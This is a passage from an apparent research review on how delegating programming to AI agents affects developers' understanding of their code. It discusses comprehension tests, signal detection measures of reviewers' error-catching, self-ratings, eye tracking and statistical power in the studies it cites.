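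One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees compared distrust of agents to the early distrust of compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Most programmers no longer write those instructions themselves, and few read them. But a compiler starts from a precise program and follows the rules of a language, while an agent often has to guess what a request means. People can safely ignore the compiler's output because they understand its input. The comparison would be much stronger for an agent that worked from a complete specification, as the agents that translated Bun nearly did.

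Debt can also be worth taking on. Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, points out that people often borrow deliberately, for example by taking out a mortgage to buy a house earlier. Suppose it would take three hours to understand a new feature today and eight hours in a year, when everyone has forgotten the details. If there is a one in five chance that anyone will need to understand it, waiting means an average of 1.6 hours of work, so it is better to wait. If the chance is one in two, the average is four hours, and it is better to learn the feature now. Waiting is clearly better for prototype code that a team will soon throw away.

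This calculation treats each feature separately, which makes waiting look better than it is. A fault may involve five features that nobody understands, and the team may have to learn all five while the site is down. Unlike most borrowers, a team with comprehension debt also doesn't know how large its debt is.

Owners may struggle with AI-assisted code because the code itself is hard to follow or because they know too little about it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) had developers extend code that other people had written with AI help. This kind of experiment can test whether AI-assisted code is harder for newcomers to work with, but not how much understanding the original owners lost by delegating, because the participants had never owned the code.

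### Evidence over years

Comprehension debt is a claim about what happens over months and years, but Ahmad's students worked for eight weeks, and Lyu and colleagues interviewed each developer once. A study by He and colleagues followed a software company for more than two years, but it measured the company's pull requests, not what its developers understood. Experiments that find a loss of comprehension after one session can't show whether people catch up later, when they have to repair the code.

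To find out, researchers would have to follow comparable teams that delegate different amounts of work, and regularly test what their members can explain and change without help. They would also need to record how long repairs take, especially after a key person leaves or when an agent can't fix a fault. If understanding fell but repairs stayed quick, the teams would have lost knowledge they didn't need. If repairs became slower, researchers would still have to separate the effect of lost understanding from the effect of messier code.

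Such a study would also have to include abandoned projects. A team that can no longer change its product may start again with a new one, and a study of surviving projects would miss the abandoned one.

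## What the tests of understanding measure

A study that followed teams for years would still need a way to test what they understood. Researchers have used such different tests that the same person could do well on one and badly on another.

*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) criticises the field for never agreeing on a definition, so in practice comprehension is whatever a study's tasks measure. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) sorts those tasks into four kinds: giving information about code, giving an opinion of it, debugging it and maintaining it. The students who built zic-zac-zoe with an agent were much worse than chatbot users at recognising their own code, about as good at predicting the effect of a change, and slightly better at extending the game. A researcher using only one of these tests could have reported a large loss, no loss or a small gain.

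| Test | What it can show | What it can miss | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall questions | Memory of names and code | Whether the person can reason about the code | Balepur and colleagues |
| Purpose questions | Whether the person knows what a piece of code is for | Whether they could find that piece, or say how it fits with the rest | Balepur and colleagues |
| Change questions | Whether the person can predict the effect of an edit | Whether they know this program, if general knowledge is enough | Balepur and colleagues |
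| Faults planted after the work is finished | Whether the person notices that working code has changed | Whether they would notice a fault that was always there | *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* |
| Faults present from the start | Whether checking finds a real defect | How people would do with other defects | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Extension task | Whether the person can build on the work | Whether success came from understanding or from good starting code | Balepur and colleagues |
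| Quiz on general knowledge | What the person learned about a library | What they know about their own program | Shen and Tamkin |
| Graded explanation | Whether the person can say how the work came about and how it functions | Anything they know but don't mention | Qiao and colleagues |
| Self-rating | What the person believes | Whatever they don't know they missed | All of these except the quiz and the graded explanation |
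| Gaze and physiological signals | Where the eyes rest, and how the body responds | What the person is thinking | Dissanayake and colleagues |

A working product is poor evidence of understanding, so the table doesn't include it. In a study by Balepur and colleagues, students' backgrounds and tools explained 40% of the variation in their comprehension. Adding the accuracy of each student's game raised this only to 42%.

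*Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes levels of understanding, from reading the symbols to explaining in abstract terms what the code does. It also describes "black-box" understanding, which is knowing enough to use code without knowing how it works. Many people who delegate need only black-box understanding for most of their work. The owner of the booking site can know exactly what happens when a customer cancels and still fail every recall question.

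### Catching more errors by rejecting more work

Another problem with tests of error detection is that a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more work. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work and how readily they reject work in general.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 50 faulty outputs and 50 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
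|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected (hits) | 40% | 60% |
| Correct outputs rejected (false alarms) | 10% | 30% |
| Correct judgments out of 100 | 65 | 65 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.78 |

B catches more errors, and both are right equally often, but A is better at telling the two kinds of output apart. To see why, imagine that every output arouses some amount of suspicion and that the reviewer rejects anything above a personal threshold. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, assuming that both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The formula is

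$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A this gives −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.03, and for B it gives 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

If A were suspicious enough to reject 30% of correct outputs, as B does, A would catch about 69% of the faulty ones, compared with B's 60%. A is therefore better at telling faulty outputs from correct ones, although B rejects outputs more readily.

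B may still be more useful in some jobs. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, B will catch ten more of them than A but wrongly reject 190 more correct ones. That is worthwhile if missing a fault does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, though asking A to be more suspicious would be better still.

A study that shows people only faulty work can't distinguish those who are better at spotting errors from those who reject more of everything. If reviewer A rejects 40% of the faulty work and reviewer B rejects 60%, B scores higher, but someone who rejected 60% of all work at random would score as well as B. Including correct work helps only if the researchers report how often people rejected it. The summaries of the physician study don't give that rate.

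The problem is less serious when people have to find and fix the fault, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because they can't fix a missing refund just by suspecting that something is wrong. But a lower threshold for suspecting a fault could still explain part of the improvement in the second round.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of displaying an agent's work. People rejected 52% of wrong answers with the citation display and 39% with the flowchart, but they also rejected 17% of correct answers with citations and 8% with the flowchart. By a rough calculation, d′, which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, was about 1.0 with citations and 1.1 with the flowchart. The citations may therefore have made people more likely to reject answers in general, whether or not they were correct.

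With the third display, which listed requirements and assumptions, people rejected no correct answers, so their false-alarm rate was zero. A rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers adjust the rate. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces zero with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. With about a dozen correct answers, this adjustment gives a d′ of about 2.1. A single false alarm would have lowered it to about 1.8, so samples this small can't support precise comparisons.

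Signal detection theory also changes how to read Kaufman and Murali's result that programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of wrong ones. The programmers were judging a mixture of both kinds, so the two figures reflect a single ability to tell them apart, combined with a leaning towards acceptance. Their hit rate for wrong assertions was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, which implies a d′ of about 0.6. With the same ability and no leaning towards acceptance, they would have got about 62% of each kind right.

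*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the distinction to examine how a long trace affects an overseer. A long trace could make errors harder to recognise, which would lower d′, or make the overseer more inclined to reject any work, sound or not. The overseers in that study are language models, but the same question applies to people.

### Understanding, confidence and thoroughness

The evidence on self-ratings looks contradictory. In two coding experiments, people who said they understood their code better also did better on the tests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who had caught a defect and people who had missed it were about equally confident that the code was correct, but their ratings of thoroughness differed.

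These are probably different judgments. People can check whether they understand their code by trying to recall how it works, and if they can't, that is evidence that they don't understand it. They can also remember roughly how much checking they did. But to judge whether the code is correct, they need to know about its defects, and a silent defect produces no error for them to notice. A participant who never thought of testing a refund had no reason to be less confident that the code was correct.

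The experiment's procedure also pushed confidence up, because participants moved on once the code had passed the checks and they were satisfied with it. People who work until they feel confident will be confident at the end whether or not they found the defect.

The positive results are also weaker than they first appear. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of how easily they could add features explained about a fifth of the variation in their extension scores, and ratings of their own understanding explained about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores. But the analysis combined both groups. Agent users rated their understanding lower and scored lower on comprehension, and this difference between the groups could make those two measures correlate even if no student knew how they compared with others using the same tool.

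*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* avoids this problem by controlling for whether people had used the assistant. Each extra point of self-rated understanding was associated with about 20% less time per fault, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 35%. The scale left little room for differences, since 24 of 33 people gave themselves the top score for the code they had written by hand. How well people said they understood the task description didn't predict their speed, so the link with speed seems to be specific to understanding the code.

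Dissanayake and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings. People rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent more time than usual (a correlation of 0.26) or ran the code more often than usual (0.16). But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not reliably check more than people who gave themselves low ones. An employee who reports a 4 has therefore not necessarily checked more carefully than a colleague who reports a 3. If an employee who usually reports a 4 reports a 2, they may have checked less than usual, and a manager could ask why.

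A better test would collect all three ratings in one experiment, for both correct and faulty work, before people learn how they did. It would also have people report their confidence at a fixed time, rather than letting them continue until they felt sure.

### Eye movements and heart rates

Researchers want to measure attention without asking people about it. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart activity and breathing.

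Across all the silent-defect tasks, people who resolved the defect averaged 147 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) a minute, compared with 167 for people who didn't. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute on the task they got right. This can happen if people who are good at finding defects also tend to move their eyes less. After adjustments for time, round and task order, the link within individuals was too uncertain to rely on. An alarm triggered by a fixed fixation rate might therefore flag people who usually move their eyes more, rather than moments when someone is careless.

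The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. None of the watch's measures differed reliably between correct and defective code, or between defects that participants caught and those they missed. Arousal fell during the session, probably because participants were getting used to the laboratory. Averages over a whole task could also hide a brief reaction, such as surprise at an unexpected total.

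The one promising signal, the share of time spent not typing, was also easier to collect. The researchers tested 21 keyboard and cursor measures, so about one should look significant by chance, but this share differed enough between resolved and missed defects that chance is unlikely to explain it.

### What the design decides

What an experiment measures depends on its comparison group. Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot that made people write most of the code, while Shen and Tamkin compared a chat assistant with no AI. Neither experiment measured how much understanding people would lose by switching from an ordinary chat assistant to an agent, which is the choice many people now face. The loss may be smaller than in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, because people who copy a chat assistant's code haven't written it either.

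Whether people expect a test also matters. The zic-zac-zoe students and the participants in the planted-fault experiment had no warning, so those studies better represent people who accept work and forget about it than maintainers who know they will return to the code. However, participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were warned, and AI users still scored lower.

Finally, tests differ in whether people can look at the work while answering. Balepur and colleagues hid the students' files during the questions. With the files open, anyone could have answered the recall questions by searching for a name. The owner of a real booking site can open the files too, so an owner who would score low on recall may need only a minute to find the answer. But they have to know there is something to look up, so memory is most useful when nothing prompts a search, as when someone proposes a change that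 would conflict with a rule elsewhere in the code.

When people can see the work, researchers can also record which parts they wrongly mark as faulty. In the planted-fault experiment, participants made 17 wrong markings in unseen code and three in code they had written by hand. They also found a smaller share of the faults in unseen code, so they were worse at telling good lines from bad ones there, and greater caution can't explain the extra wrong markings.

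### What 54 people can show

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a study with 27 people in each group has 80% power only if the true effect is about d = 0.78 or more, which is roughly the size researchers call large. If the true effect is medium (d = 0.5), the study has only about 44% power.

| True effect (Cohen's d) | People needed in each group for 80% power |
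|---|---|
| 0.78 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 176 |

This is why finding no difference on the change questions is weak evidence that agents do no harm there. The 95% interval around that result extends to about half a standard deviation in favour of either group.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 27 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is at least about 0.55. If the true effect were 0.4, every significant result in the expected direction would overstate it. Shen and Tamkin's effect of 0.74, from 26 people in each group, may well be too high for this reason. The effect for the zic-zac-zoe students, who had trouble recognising their own code, is so large (d = 1.87) that some exaggeration wouldn't change the conclusion.

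Comparisons within a group have much less statistical power. Six students accepted the agent's edits automatically and seven accepted them file by file. With so few students, the comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 1.7 standard deviations or more.

Testing each person under both conditions, as in the planted-fault experiment, reduces the number of people needed to detect an effect. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, 35 people are enough to detect an effect of about 0.5.

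### Linking requests, actions and explanations

*Beyond the Prompt*, by Qiao and colleagues, combines evidence of what ten experienced developers wrote to the agent, what they did on screen, and how well they could explain the result. The researchers call this method "Say, Do, Understand".

For the first part, they sorted 380 prompts by what each asked for, what information it gave and how it directed the agent. For the second, they divided the screen recordings into 14 activities, such as reading code, watching the agent and testing the application. For the third, they asked each developer after each task to describe how the work had gone, for up to three points, and to explain how the solution worked, for up to four. Graders compared the explanation with the code the developer had submitted, so a good description of some other solution wouldn't earn full marks.

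The method distinguishes between developers asking the agent to check its work and checking it themselves. Developers with lower understanding scores asked the agent to verify its work in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for those with higher scores. The types of developer who asked most often also spent the least time running tests from the command line themselves. A researcher who saw only the prompts might have concluded that the developers with lower scores were more careful.

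Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the sample for test results as for understanding. Of the other two, one was the developer who passed most of the tests without really looking at any files, and the other passed only 31 of 136 tests but scored 10 out of 14 for understanding. The divisions are fragile, though, because a developer who passed 67 tests counted as high-performing and one who passed 65 counted as low-performing.

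The understanding score also combines how well developers explain the code with how well they describe the process. Across the two tasks, a developer could earn six of the 14 points for a clear account of the process without explaining the code at all. Three language models graded the answers, and the researchers revised the grading rules until the models' grades closely matched. This makes the grades consistent, but they could still be wrong.

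Other methods would test whether understanding lasts. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) recommends asking students to explain their work aloud, locate a defect, or make a change some time after they finished. A delayed change request is especially useful because it comes after people have forgotten the conversation with the AI. The paper also describes a meta-analysis of AI in science and engineering education in which results differed between tests of knowledge and tests of skill, so performance on one kind of test may not predict performance on the other.

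### Students, older models and current agents

The exact percentages from these experiments probably won't apply to agents in late 2026, since most of the experiments used older or weaker models. Even *Beyond the Prompt*, which observed developers in March 2026, warns that agents have already changed.

Findings that depend on what people did should last longer than findings that depend on what the model could do. A better agent won't help people remember decisions they never made or tell them about a defect that neither they nor the agent tested for. Dissanayake and colleagues planted their defects, so model quality didn't determine what participants had to find. A better model would mainly change how often people encounter such defects, and which kinds.

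According to a model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people do better by accepting more of an AI's advice when it is more accurate than they are, and worse when it is less accurate. If agents have improved since 2025, a rejection rate that suited them then may be too high now. If users reject less work as agents improve, that isn't by itself evidence of complacency. Researchers would need hit and false-alarm rates to find out whether users had become less able to recognise faults or had sensibly raised their threshold for rejecting work.

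How well students represent professionals is less clear. Background knowledge predicted comprehension among both agent users and chatbot users, so professionals would probably score higher with either tool, but the gap between the tools might remain. Years of work may matter less than skill. In the planted-fault experiment, each extra year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per fault, after controlling for self-rated proficiency. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the developer who could explain nothing had at least three years of professional experience with that kind of application.

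Professionals also work on projects they know and will have to maintain, and a single session can't reproduce that. Balepur and colleagues suggest quizzing people after every few projects to see how their understanding changes. They have released their design, interface and data, so repeating the original experiment with a current agent would mainly require more students, for about two hours each.
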